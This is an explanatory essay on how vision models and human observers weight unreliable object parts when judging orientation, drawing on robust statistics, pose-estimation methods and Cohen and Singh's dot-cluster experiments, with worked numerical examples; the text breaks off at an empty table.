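# Whether Vision Models Discount Unreliable Object Parts When Judging Orientation, and How Attacks and Spurious Cues Exploit the Weighting

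## Object parts, orientation and the weight a part receives

Orientation estimation is the task of working out from an image which way an object points. Robots depend on it to grasp things, and driving software uses it to judge where a car or a pedestrian is heading. Evidence from different parts of the image can conflict. Suppose a thin rod lies on a table with a short peg sticking out of it near one end. If the peg belongs to the object and the estimate is meant to sum up the whole shape, perhaps the peg should change the estimate a little. If the peg is a scrap of something else that happens to touch the rod, it should not. A model could also take the peg into account but give it less weight than the same amount of rod. Whether vision models do this, and whether an attacker can exploit it, depends on what "orientation", "part" and "weight" mean, and all three are hard to define.

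### Axis, facing direction and pose

For a flat shape or a scatter of dots, the simplest kind of orientation is an axis in the image plane. The standard choice is the principal axis, which Cohen, Singh and Maloney (2008), in *Perceptual segmentation and the perceived orientation of dot clusters*, describe as the line that minimises the sum of squared distances to the dots, measured perpendicular to the line. To compute it, subtract the average position from every dot and collect the products of the remaining offsets in the covariance matrix

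$$C=\begin{pmatrix} s_{xx} & s_{xy}\\ s_{xy} & s_{yy}\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $s_{xx}$ is the average squared horizontal offset, $s_{yy}$ the average squared vertical offset and $s_{xy}$ the average product of the two. The principal axis is the leading eigenvector of $C$, that is, the direction along which the dots spread out most. This is the same line as before. A dot's squared distance from the centre is fixed, and by Pythagoras it splits into a piece along the line and a piece across it, so the line that makes the second smallest makes the first largest. For a shape wider than it is tall, the angle is

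$$\theta=\tfrac12\arctan\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_{xx}-s_{yy}}$$

In a numerical example, the rod is nine dots in a row, at horizontal positions −4 to 4, and the peg is three dots stacked above position 3, at heights 1, 2 and 3. The rod alone has an axis at 0 degrees. If all twelve dots count equally, the axis is at 10.7 degrees.

The calculation does not distinguish one end of the rod from the other. Rotating the shape by 180 degrees reverses the sign of every offset, but the matrix contains only products of two offsets, so it does not change. The axis angle therefore repeats every 180 degrees, so 10 and 190 degrees describe the same line.

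A facing direction repeats only every 360 degrees, so finding it requires knowing which end of the object is the front, and the covariance matrix does not contain that information. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) lists features people use to tell which way an object faces, such as faces, headlights and entrances. When those features are weak, the typical mistake is to reverse the direction. In *Designing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Continuous Object Orientation Estimation*, Hara, Vemulapalli and Chellappa (2017) trained networks to read the heading of cars and found that many of the failures were errors of about 180 degrees, with the correct axis but the opposite direction. These errors were concentrated on a car whose front and rear look alike.

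The fullest description is the 6D pose, which gives the object's rotation and position relative to the camera, with three numbers for each. A robot needs all six to push a connector into a tight socket.

### Objects with several correct answers

A plain rectangle looks the same at 5 degrees as it does at 185 degrees. *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation* (2026) uses this case to explain why symmetry interferes with training. When one picture comes with several different labels, a network tends to converge on the mean of the possible poses, if it converges at all. The mean of 5 and 185 is 95 degrees, which is at right angles to the rectangle's long side and is the largest possible error for an axis.

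One remedy is to train the network to output all the valid answers at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orient Anything V2*, have their model predict a probability for each of 360 directions around the vertical, and the target they train it on has the form

$$P(i)\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(\alpha(i-\varphi))}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the direction of a front, $\sigma$ sets the width of the peaks and $\alpha$ is the number of valid fronts. A car has $\alpha=1$ and one peak. An object that looks the same after half a turn has $\alpha=2$ and two peaks, 180 degrees apart. With $\alpha=0$ the curve is flat, which is the right answer for a ball. Seen this way, an axis is simply a direction with two valid fronts.

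An object's symmetry also depends on which parts are visible. A mug with its handle showing has one correct pose. When the handle is hidden, the mug becomes, as *THE-Pose* (2025) puts it, effectively cylindrical, and any rotation about its upright axis fits the image. *ASM-6D* (2026) demonstrates this with a single cup. From each capture, it drew 16,384 random sets of matches between the observation and a shape model, and fitted a pose to each set. The poses formed one tight cluster when the handle was visible, but when it was occluded they spread across several kinds of shape completion, some with a handle and some without, each with its own distribution of rotations.

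How reliable a part is, and so how much weight it should get, depends on the quantity being estimated. A good estimator therefore shouldn't simply give little weight to small parts that stick out. The mug's handle carries almost no information about which way the upright axis leans, but nearly all the information about the mug's rotation around that axis. The peg pulls the estimated axis away from the rod's true axis, but it is also the only thing that distinguishes one end of the rod from the other.

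### What counts as a part

Any subset of an object is physically a part of it, but people find only a few subsets natural. A table's legs and top look like parts, while the upper half of one leg plus an adjoining bit of the top looks contrived (Singh and Hoffman, 2001, *Part-Based Representations of Visual Shape and Implications for Visual Cognition*). Singh and Hoffman explain that when two solid shapes join at random, they almost always meet in a concave crease, so dividing a shape where its outline bends inwards most sharply is a good way to find its parts. They review experiments in which people's judgements follow this rule. A peg meets a rod at two such bends, one on each side, and an arm meets a torso in the same way. *Salience of visual parts* (Hoffman and Singh, 1997) proposes that some parts are more prominent than others, depending on at least the part's size relative to the whole,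 how far it protrudes and how strong its boundary is.

Pose estimators work with units other than object parts. *HccePose(BF)* (2025) groups methods that match image points to a 3D model according to the local evidence they use. Some predict the image positions of a few keypoints, such as the corners of the box that encloses the object. Others predict which point on the object's surface each pixel on the object shows.

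A transformer, the kind of network behind most recent vision models, usually starts by cutting the image into a grid of square patches and converting each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The patch edges don't follow the outlines of objects or their parts, so one patch may hold half the peg and some tabletop, and a person's arm may run across dozens of patches.

"Part" therefore has to be defined loosely, as a local piece of an object or image that supplies evidence about orientation. This definition covers both a single token and an arm, but the weight a network places on a token is a different quantity from the weight it places on an arm, and only the weight on the arm can be compared with human data.

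### The weight of a part

The cleanest definition of a part's weight comes from Cohen and colleagues, who measured how much a small group of dots counted in people's judgements. They calculated the principal axis with each dot of the main body counting as 1 and each dot of the other part counting as some fraction $\omega$, both in the average position and in the covariance matrix. The part's weight is the value of $\omega$ that reproduces the observer's answer. For the rod and peg, the correspondence is as follows.

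| Weight of the peg | Resulting axis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 degrees |
| 0.5 | 6.6 degrees |
| 1 | 10.7 degrees |

An observer who sets a line at 6.6 degrees has, in effect, given the peg half weight. The number describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether anyone performed a weighted calculation. That makes it usable for neural networks, where there may be no single internal quantity to look up. For a facing direction or a 6D pose there is no principal axis to fit, but the idea carries over: compare how far the answer moves when the part moves with how far it would move if the part counted in full. (Statisticians describe the first of these with an influence function.)

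A part's weight is separate from its size. If the peg has six dots instead of three, in the same places and still with a weight of 1 each, the axis moves to 15.1 degrees. The peg has more effect only because it has more dots.

Three other quantities are easier to mistake for a part's weight. The first is visibility. The peg can be fully visible and have weight 0, and the visible half of a half-hidden limb can have full weight. The second is brightness on an attribution map, which colours each pixel by its contribution to a model's output. A common type uses the gradient, which is how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. The third is the loss of accuracy when someone deletes the part and runs the model again.

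The rod without its peg is enough to show that the last two differ from weight. An estimator that computes the ordinary principal axis gives every dot weight 1 by construction. Making the dot at the right-hand end slightly heavier doesn't move the axis, since the dot already lies on it, so a gradient map is black there. Deleting the dot doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the other eight still lie on the same line. Both tests miss the dot's weight because its position agrees with the others. Lifting it three units off the line turns the axis by 12.4 degrees.

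With the peg back in place, deletion can even mislead in the opposite direction. If the correct answer is the direction of the rod, removing a peg of weight 1 reduces the error from 10.7 degrees to zero. A part's weight can be measured only by moving the part so that it disagrees with the rest.

### Three kinds of system

A direct regressor is a network that takes in an image and outputs the angle or pose itself. The output format matters because 359 degrees and 1 degree are close on the circle but far apart as numbers. Hara and colleagues compared three designs on photographs of cars. Two represented the angle as a point on a circle and had mean errors of 22.9 and 26.7 degrees. The third chose among discrete directions and then blended the resulting probabilities, which reduced the mean error to 12.6 degrees and the median to 3.0. A few reversals among many accurate answers could explain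 the gap between that mean and median. *Orient Anything V2* is a current direct regressor that uses a transformer to mix the image's tokens and makes its prediction from one extra learned token. Its median error ranges from about 15 to 36 degrees over five sets of images, so a ten-degree shift caused by a peg would be indistinguishable from ordinary error on any single photograph. A test for such a shift has to compare the same image with the part in different places. This kind of regressor has no step that lists the parts and assigns weights to them, so any weighting is learned in training.

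Two-stage pipelines find the evidence in one step and combine it in another. In *DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026), a network first locates known points of the object in the image. A geometric solver then finds the rotation and position that would make the 3D model's points land where the network put them, a problem known as Perspective-n-Point (PnP). *HccePose(BF)* reports that researchers moved to this design because early direct regressors handled occlusion and cluttered backgrounds poorly. The drawbacks, according to *TinyDETR-Pose* (2026), are that errors in the first stage can carry through to the pose, and that the network usually cannot learn from the final pose error because the solving step blocks the training signal. The separation makes it easier to study how points are weighted, because the points are explicit and one can check which of them the solver used. The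 two designs overlap, since some regressors use predicted surface points as a guide, and *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation* (2024) counts two more families, which match templates or collect votes.

Multimodal models are language models that also accept images, and they answer in words. Tasnim and colleagues test them with multiple-choice questions. Some are coarse, such as whether a car is facing towards the camera or away from it, and others ask for an angle. Every question includes the option "Cannot be determined", which is the correct choice for a ball. Weights are hard to measure from answers in words. If the options divide the circle into four quarters, a shift of 10.7 degrees changes which option is right for only about one starting direction in eight. For the other seven, the reply doesn't show the peg's influence.

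### How pose papers score an answer

Much of the evidence on 6D pose comes as a single score, ADD accuracy. *Recent Advances in 3D Object and Hand Pose Estimation* (2020) credits the measure to Hinterstoisser, Lepetit and colleagues, in *Model Based Training, Detection and Pose Estimation of Texture-Less 3D Objects*. Place the object's 3D model in the true pose and again in the predicted pose, and average the distance between corresponding points:

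$$\text{ADD}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{M\in V}\lVert T_{\text{pred}}(M)-T_{\text{true}}(M)\rVert$$

$V$ is the set of model points, and $T$ moves a point into a given pose. A prediction counts as correct if ADD is below 10% of the object's diameter, and ADD accuracy is the share of correct predictions. For symmetric objects, a variant called ADD-S (or ADI) measures the distance from each point to the nearest point of the model in its true pose, so an equivalent pose adds no error.

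Both ADD and ADD-S are coarse measures of how much weight an estimator gives each part. The rod with its peg has a diameter of 8 units, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Turning the object by 10.7 degrees about the middle of the rod gives an ADD of only 0.48, so an estimator that follows the peg completely passes, as does one that ignores it. The error reaches the threshold only at about 18 degrees. ADD-S is even looser. If the object is turned end for end, the rod lands on itself and only the three peg dots are out of place, so the average error is 0.5 and the completely reversed pose passes. *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (2020) criticizes this measure more generally because it can yield low errors for visibly different poses. That benchmark uses other measures, including MSSD, which takes the largest displacement of any point after allowing for the object's symmetries. Because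 MSSD uses the maximum instead of the average, the many well-placed points on the rod cannot dilute the error at the peg.

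## What robust estimation predicts about a bad part

Robust statistics studies estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Much of its early work dealt with the simple problem of finding the centre of a set of readings, but the ideas also apply to orientation. They give exact rules for how much a suspicious part should count, and we can use those rules as a standard for judging how a person or a network weighs the parts.

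### A small share of bad data

Suppose most readings come from a well-behaved distribution $F$, such as a normal curve around the true value, and a share $\varepsilon$ comes from some other distribution $H$. Together they follow the contamination model

$$F_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon H$$

$H$ is unknown, so statisticians usually judge an estimate by how well it performs under the worst $H$. For a picture of an object, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the evidence that comes from bad parts, and $H$ describes what those parts indicate.

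Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits Tukey with recognising, in a 1960 paper, how sensitive some standard methods are to contamination too slight to notice. On clean normal data, the mean is the best estimate of the centre, and the median's variance is about 57% larger. If 10% of the readings have three times the usual standard deviation, the mean's variance rises by 80%, and the two variances become about equal. With more contamination than that, the median is the better choice.

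To see what one bad value does, put all the bad data at a single value $x$ and shrink their share towards zero. The result is the influence function:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

$T$ is the estimate and $\delta_x$ is a distribution with all its mass at $x$. Hampel (1974) treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For the mean, it equals $x$ minus the true centre, so it grows without bound as $x$ moves away from the centre. For the median, it is constant on either side of the centre, so a reading that is slightly too high shifts the estimate as much as one that is far too high.

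Tukey called his version for real data the sensitivity curve. You compute it by adding one made-up reading to the sample, recomputing the estimate, and multiplying the change by the sample size. A displacement test similarly moves one part of a shape step by step and records how far the judged orientation shifts with it.

The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of bad data. For larger amounts, Hampel (1971) defined the breakdown point in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* as the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. The mean has a breakdown point of 0 because a single bad reading can move it any distance, however many good readings there are. The median's is one half. If four of nine readings go to infinity, the median still lies within the range of the other five.

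If an estimate of a centre shifts with the data when all the readings shift together, it cannot be reliable when half the readings are bad. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) proves this with an argument that applies just as well to parts of an object. Suppose five of ten readings are near 0 and five are near 300. Either group could be the good one, and the numbers are the same in both cases, so an estimate cannot be safe in both.

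Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explains that he used the breakdown point to judge how far a straight-line extrapolation from the influence function can be trusted. As a rule of thumb, the extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable a little beyond half of it. He also recalls Maronna's 1976 result that well-behaved estimators in several dimensions have a breakdown point of at most one divided by the number of dimensions, which is less encouraging for vision. Huber, however, thinks it is as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% as to accept uncritically one below 5%.

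### Penalties, pulls and weights

The mean is the value $T$ that minimises the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual $r$ is the difference between a reading $x_i$ and $T$. An M-estimator replaces the square with another penalty $\rho$ and minimises $\sum_i\rho(x_i-T)$. Peter Huber introduced this family in a 1964 article that Stigler (2010) describes as an astonishing and unexpected accomplishment.

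Huber's penalty is $\tfrac12r^2$ for residuals of size up to a threshold $k$ and $k\lvert r\rvert-\tfrac12k^2$ beyond it, so it changes from a parabola to a straight line. A redescending penalty levels off. Tukey's biweight, the most popular of these, rises smoothly until $\lvert r\rvert$ reaches a threshold $c$ and is constant beyond it.

The slope of the penalty, $\psi=\rho'$, measures how strongly a reading pulls on the estimate. The reading's weight is this slope divided by its residual.

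| Penalty | Pull on the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $r$ at any distance | 1 |
| Huber | $r$ up to $k$, then constant at $k$ | 1 up to $k$, then $k/\lvert r\rvert$ |
| Biweight | $r(1-r^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 | $(1-r^2/c^2)^2$ up to $c$, then 0 |

At the minimum the pulls balance, which is the same as saying that $T$ is the weighted mean of the readings. But the weights depend on the residuals, and the residuals depend on $T$. Iteratively reweighted least squares deals with the circularity by alternating:

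1. Start from some estimate, such as the mean or the median.
2. Compute each reading's residual.
3. Turn each residual into a weight.
4. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate, and go back to step 2 until it stops changing.

Suppose five parts of an object indicate angles of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees, and a sixth indicates 40. The mean is 15. With Huber's penalty and $k=3$ degrees, the first pass gives the sixth part a weight of $3/25=0.12$. Some of the good parts also lose weight because they are more than 3 degrees from the starting estimate of 15. The weighted mean is 11.5. Two more passes give 10.7 and then 10.6, where the estimate settles.

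The next table shows the answer for three values of the sixth reading. The biweight uses $c=6$ degrees and starts from the median.

| Estimate | Sixth part at 13 | At 40 | At 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.5 | 15 | 23.3 |
| Median | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Huber | 10.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Biweight | 10.5 | 10 | 10 |

At 13 degrees the sixth part doesn't stand out, and all four estimates agree. Farther out, only the biweight ends up ignoring the part. Huber's penalty limits its effect, but the part keeps a pull of 3 however far it moves, because its weight is inversely proportional to its residual.

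The drawback is that a redescending estimator can settle on different values depending on where it starts. If the biweight starts at 40 degrees instead of at the median, the five good parts are all more than 6 degrees away and get weight 0, so the estimate stays at 40. Redescending estimators also have a slightly lower breakdown point. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, shows that it is one half for a pull that is bounded and never turns back towards zero, and typically slightly less for a penalty with a ceiling. Huber also says the biweight's pull falls off too steeply, and prefers earlier redescending designs by Hampel.

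A bad reading can still shift the mean after the extremes are dropped. Dropping the highest and lowest of the six readings leaves a mean of 10.5, while doing the same to the five good readings alone leaves a mean of 10. The means differ because the reading at 40 is dropped in place of the highest good reading, which stays in.

### A principal axis with one part out of line

The principal axis is a least-squares fit, so it should have the mean's weaknesses. A worked example shows how bad they are. The main part holds 90% of the mass and is centred at the origin, with variance 4 along its axis and 1 across it. A second part, so compact that its own spread is negligible, holds the other 10% at a point 2 units along the axis and $\Delta$ units to one side.

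The covariance matrix has two sources. The main part's own spread contributes 0.9 times its variances, and the gap between the two centres contributes $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ times the products of the offsets:

$$s_{xx}=3.6+0.09\cdot 2^2=3.96,\qquad s_{yy}=0.9+0.09\,\Delta^2,\qquad s_{xy}=0.09\cdot 2\Delta=0.18\,\Delta$$

The angle follows from $\tan2\theta=2s_{xy}/(s_{xx}-s_{yy})$.

| $\Delta$ | $s_{yy}$ | $s_{xy}$ | $2s_{xy}/(s_{xx}-s_{yy})$ | Turn of the axis |
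|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.72 / 2.70 | 7.5 degrees |
| 4 | 2.34 | 0.72 | 1.44 / 1.62 | 20.8 degrees |
| 6 | 4.14 | 1.08 | 2.16 / −0.18 | 47.4 degrees |

In the last row the denominator is negative because the whole is now taller than it is wide, so the doubled angle is between 90 and 180 degrees. It is 94.8 degrees, which makes the angle itself 47.4 degrees.

A tenth of the mass has turned the axis by more than 45 degrees, and moving that mass farther out brings the turn arbitrarily close to 90 degrees, the worst possible error. A smaller share can do the same from farther away. With 1% of the mass, the turn reaches 45 degrees at about 17 units. The principal axis has a breakdown point of 0 in the sense that any share of bad mass, however small, can bring the error arbitrarily close to its maximum.

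According to the influence function of the principal axis, a small mass $\varepsilon$ at position $(x,y)$ turns the axis of a main part with variances 4 and 1 by about $\varepsilon\,xy/(4-1)$ radians. A dot on the axis has no effect, however far out it is, because $xy$ is zero there. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula predicts rotations of 7.6, 15.3 and 22.9 degrees from the mildest displacement to the most severe, while the true values are 7.5, 20.8 and 47.4. The formula is nearly exact for the mild displacement but gives less than half the true rotation for the severe one. Failures of this kind led Hampel to want a second measure.

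If the second part gets a weight of 0.1, its mass falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the total mass to 0.91, so the factor of 0.09 becomes $0.9\times0.01/0.91=0.0099$. At $\Delta=6$, this gives $s_{xx}=3.640$, $s_{yy}=1.256$ and $s_{xy}=0.119$. Then $\tan2\theta=0.237/2.384$, so the turn is 2.8 degrees instead of 47.4.

The hard part is arriving at the 0.1. Cohen and colleagues tried a standard method on simulated versions of their dot clusters. It finds the principal axis of all the dots, measures each dot's distance from that line, and divides by the standard deviation of those distances to get a score $z$. Dots with $z$ up to 1.5 keep full weight, and the others get $1.5/z^2$. The method then recomputes the axis with the new weights and repeats. (They describe the weights as Huber-type, but these fall faster than Huber's, so the method is redescending.) Across 300 simulated fits at each displacement,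 the secondary cluster's influence was clear at small distances and weaker at large ones.

In the example above, the same method helps at $\Delta=4$ but starts to fail at $\Delta=6$. At $\Delta=4$, the second part has $z=1.90$ and a weight of 0.42, which brings the axis back from 20.8 to about 8 degrees if the main part keeps its full weight. At $\Delta=6$, the first axis is tilted so far that it passes close to the second part, which has a $z$ of only 1.35 and keeps full weight. The dots at the ends of the main part lose weight instead. One of them, 4 units out along the true axis, has $z=1.86$ and drops to 0.43.

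Cohen and colleagues probably escaped this because their main cluster was more elongated, 2.5 times as long as it was wide, which makes the first fit harder to distort. The general problem is well known, and Loh warns in lecture notes on robust statistics that outliers may be hard to recognise without a somewhat robust estimate to begin with. A far-off part also inflates the standard deviation, which its distance is divided by, so a compact tenth of the data can never have a $z$ above 3, however far away it is. The usual replacement is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their median. Dividing it by 0.6745 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data, and according to *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* it has the same breakdown point as the median.

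If the method starts instead from the main part's own axis and scale, the second part at $\Delta=6$ has $z=6$ and a weight of 0.04, and the axis turns by about 1 degree. The data and the weighting rule are the same as before, so the whole difference comes from the start. (RANSAC avoids the problem by starting many times, from small random samples.)

### Votes on a circle

Not every estimate of direction is so exposed. Suppose that each part casts a vote, an arrow of length 1 in the direction it indicates, and the estimate is the direction of the sum. Let 90% of the votes point to 0 degrees and 10% point somewhere else. The bad votes add an arrow of length 0.1 to one of length 0.9, and the most that this can turn the total is

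$$\arcsin\frac{0.1}{0.9}=6.4\text{ degrees}$$

The bad votes shift the estimated direction most when they point 96.4 degrees away from the good votes. Beyond that angle, they pull less sideways and more against the good votes, and at 180 degrees they don't change the direction. Their influence is therefore bounded here even without robust weighting.

Bad data can't send an estimate to infinity if it can only take values on a circle, so by a literal reading of the usual definitions, it never breaks down. For this reason, Ko and Guttorp (1988), in *Robustness of Estimators for Directional Data*, find some standard robustness concepts inadequate and use a standardised bias instead. By that measure the ordinary mean direction isn't robust. The example suggests why, since a shift of 6.4 degrees is more than six times the spread of good votes that agree to within 1 degree, and the ratio has no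 limit as the good votes get tighter. He and Simpson (1992), in *Robust Direction Estimation*, describe several better estimates, including a version of the median for directions, whose breakdown points approach one half as the good data become concentrated.

Six degrees is still a modest error by the standards of current pose networks. A bad part can cause a large error only if its arrow is longer. If the bad 10% have arrows of length 5, they can turn the total by up to 33.7 degrees, and if their arrows are longer than 9, they can turn it to any direction.

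The principal axis automatically gives distant dots more weight. A dot at distance $r$ from the centre, in direction $\alpha$, adds $r^2\cos2\alpha$ to $s_{xx}-s_{yy}$ and $r^2\sin2\alpha$ to $2s_{xy}$. Each dot therefore contributes an arrow of length $r^2$ at twice its angle, and the axis lies at half the angle of the sum. This gives an independent check on the 47.4 degrees. The main part's arrow has length $0.9\times(4-1)=2.7$ and points to 0 degrees. At $\Delta=6$ the second part is at a squared distance of 40, so its arrow has length $0.09\times40=3.6$ and points to 143.1 degrees. It is longer than the main part's arrow even though the second part has only a tenth of the mass. The sum has components −0.18 and 2.16, the same as in the table.

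### Three reasons to discount a part

A part may deserve less weight because it is noisy, disagrees with the other parts, or belongs to a different object. People tend to call all three kinds of part "unreliable", but each needs a different rule, and a system can follow one rule without following the others.

Noise is the textbook case. Say a pedestrian's head and arm each give an estimate of the heading, with independent errors that average to zero and standard deviations of 2 and 4 degrees. A combined estimate that gives the head a share $w$ and the arm $1-w$ has variance $w^2\sigma_h^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

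$$w=\frac{1/\sigma_h^2}{1/\sigma_h^2+1/\sigma_a^2}=\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/16}=0.8$$

The combined estimate weights each cue in proportion to its reliability, the inverse of its variance. Suppose the head indicates 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the arm indicates 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. The combined estimate is then 2.4 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.8, slightly more precise than the head alone.

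If the arm indicates 60 degrees, the estimate is 12. Inverse-variance weighting does not account for how much the cues disagree. It gives a blurred arm less weight even when the arm agrees with everything else, and it gives a sharp but wrong arm full weight however large the error. The system must be given each cue's variance in advance or infer it from something like blur, and when that information is wrong, nothing else in the rule limits the resulting error.

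Outlier rejection, by contrast, uses only the residual and needs no prior knowledge about which parts are bad. Its weakness is that a rule based on the majority can discard a part that is correct but disagrees with the others, like the mug's handle.

The last reason is that the scrap of material touching the rod isn't part of it, even though the scrap may be perfectly sharp and may even line up with the rod. Cohen and colleagues argue that residuals can't capture this, since a residual measures only how far a dot is from the axis, not whether the distant dots form a cluster of their own. When they tripled the density of dots in their simulation, the reweighting method's influence curve hardly changed, although more dots make it easier to tell one cluster from two. They also describe a case with two secondary clusters, one much farther away than the other. The far one stretches the scale of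 the residuals so much that the near one looks normal and gets almost full weight. A system that first worked out which dots belong together could ignore both clusters, and they conjecture that human vision does this.

In most pictures, all three reasons apply together. Moving a part doesn't separate them, because as the part moves away it becomes less consistent with the other parts and also looks more like a separate object. To tell the reasons apart, an experimenter has to keep the part in place and either blur it or change which object it appears to belong to.

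### Robust training is not robust inference

Papers on neural networks often describe a training loss as robust. Hara and colleagues, for example, trained one of their orientation networks with the Huber loss, which they say improves robustness against outliers. This is the same penalty as in the table above, but applied to different data. Each training image has one residual, the gap between the network's answer and the label, and the Huber loss limits how much one badly labelled or unusually difficult image can change the network. The loss doesn't compare the parts of an image with each other, and it plays no role after training.

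If every training label is the ordinary principal axis, with all dots counted equally, a network that reproduces the labels exactly has zero residuals, so both its quadratic loss and its Huber loss are zero. For the example with $\Delta=6$, it will output 47.4 degrees. Now suppose a network trains with a plain quadratic loss on images full of stray parts, with labels that follow the main object. The quadratic loss is minimized by the average correct answer for each image, which ignores the strays, so the network could learn to discount them very well. The training images and labels therefore affect how a network weights parts much more than the shape of the loss does.

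Another design by Hara and colleagues uses a loss of one minus the cosine of the angular error, so the pull on the prediction is the sine of the error. This penalty is redescending, meaning that its pull peaks at 90 degrees and falls back to zero at 180. An image with a reversed label therefore does little harm, but a reversed prediction also gets almost no correction, which they note makes training harder.

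Their most accurate design, which blends probabilities over 72 discrete directions, has a robust step at inference. It blends them by searching for the direction around which the probabilities are densest. This amounts to using a redescending penalty, since probabilities far from the peak stop affecting the result. But the probabilities are computed from the whole image, so if a misleading part has shifted them, the search will find the shifted peak.

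Meer (2020) argues in *Are Deep Neural Networks "Robust"?* that deep networks are not robust in the sense used in computer vision, where robust estimation has meant separating good data from bad and discarding the bad. This is a fair description of how a direct regressor is built. A transformer's attention does compute weights from the input, but nothing in its definition makes a weight fall when a part disagrees with the others. Meer's essay contains no experiment on how a trained network treats a bad part, though. A network without an explicit rejection step may still behave as if it had one, so its behavior has to be measured.

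### Four predictions

If a system combines parts as a redescending estimator does, a displaced part's influence should rise and then fall as the displacement grows. If the main part in the earlier example keeps full weight and the second part gets a biweight that reaches zero 5 units from the main axis, the turn is 3.2 degrees at $\Delta=1$, 5.5 at 2, 2.3 at 4 and 0 at 6. Under equal weighting, the turn would keep growing. A Huber-type rule would stop a distant part's influence from growing but would never reduce it to zero. The test has to displace the part rather than only rotate it, because a rotated arrow's influence rises and falls even in a plain average.

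A robust estimate should also fail abruptly once the bad parts hold enough weight. Suppose three good parts indicate about 10 degrees and four bad ones indicate 40. The biweight's best fit is now 40, and it gives the three good parts as little weight as it previously gave the single bad one. A plain average would have moved toward 40 gradually. Without other information, an estimator can tolerate bad parts holding at most half the weight, so a system that gives distant parts more weight may fail well before half of the object is bad.

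Bad parts should do more harm when their errors all point the same way than when they scatter. If 40% of the readings are far too high, the median of the whole moves up by 0.97 standard deviations of the good data. If half of those bad readings are far too low instead, the median doesn't move. Many early results assumed symmetric contamination, in which errors on the two sides balance. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, also allowed for lopsided contamination and judged estimators by their mean squared error, which counts bias along with scatter. The principal axis behaves similarly up to a point. When $\Delta=4$, splitting the second part into two halves, one on each side of the main axis, reduces the turn from 20.8 degrees to zero. At $\Delta=6$, splitting no longer helps, because the two halves together make the object taller than it is wide and the axis turns by 90 degrees.

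Finally, the same small error in every part should carry over in full to the estimate. If every reading in the earlier example increases by 2 degrees, the residuals and weights stay the same, and the mean, median, Huber estimate and biweight all increase by 2 degrees. The contamination model assumes that most of the evidence is sound, but when all of it shifts slightly in the same direction, no sound parts remain to make the shifted ones stand out as outliers.

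## How people weight parts when they judge orientation

For a simple shape or a single cloud of dots, people report an orientation close to the ordinary principal axis, which gives every dot full weight. Cohen and colleagues review earlier experiments that found this for dots spread evenly over a rectangle and for dots drawn from a normal distribution, apart from a small bias towards the horizontal, the vertical and the 45-degree diagonals. People underestimate how far a solid object slants in depth but judge its direction in the image plane well. When a shape has a second, distinct part, people often stop weighting everything equally.

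### A small part on a large base

In *Perceived orientation of complex shape reflects graded part decomposition* (2006), Elias Cohen and Manish Singh studied how a shape's parts affect its perceived orientation. They used flat shapes with a small part sticking out of a large base, and varied the part's area and how sharply the outline bent where the part joined the base. Observers turned a probe to match the shape's orientation in one task and chose between two alternatives in the other.

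When the bends where the part met the base were gentle, people's average orientation setting was near the principal axis of the whole shape. As the bends became sharper, the average moved towards the axis of the base alone, as if people were giving the part less weight. This suggests that a peg that meets a rod at two sharp corners should count for less than a smooth bulge of the same area. A rule based on residuals does not explain this, because a sharper corner need not move the part farther from the axis.

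Matching a probe to an odd shape has no right answer, so observers might have given the answers they guessed the experimenters wanted. Cohen and Singh (2007), in *Geometric determinants of shape segmentation*, used a task with right answers, asking people to identify pieces of an outline. People were more accurate when a piece ended at concave bends than when it ended elsewhere, and the sharpness of the bends again mattered. These results support the idea that sharp concave bends divide a shape into parts, but the task didn't test orientation.

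### Moving a cluster of dots away

The 2008 experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a displacement test on people. Each picture combined a large ellipse of dots with a small disc of dots off to one side. The ellipse measured 10.9 by 4.36 degrees of visual angle (dva), where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The disc's centre was always 3.27 dva from the ellipse's centre along the long axis, and 1.52, 2.61, 3.7 or 4.79 dva to the side. The disc was either 1.74 or 2.4 dva across, and the ellipse and disc shared one of three dot densities. Five observers each did 40 trials in each of the 24 resulting conditions, or 960 settings per person.

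The dots appeared for one second at a random overall angle, followed by a quarter-second mask. The observer then rotated a pattern of parallel lines to match the cluster's orientation. The instructions didn't mention a second cluster. They told observers to choose the strongest orientation if they saw several, and stated that there was no right or wrong answer.

Three strategies predict different curves:

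- With no segmentation, every dot counts equally, and the disc turns the judged axis more the farther away it is.
- With full segmentation, the observer ignores the disc, and the judged axis is that of the ellipse at every separation.
- With robust segmentation, the disc counts in full when it is close, but its influence later falls to zero, as with a redescending estimator.

The sizes of the regions are enough to work out roughly what the first strategy predicts. (The published predictions used the actual dots on each trial.)

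| Separation | Position of the smaller disc | Turn with the smaller disc | Turn with the larger disc |
|---|---|---|---|
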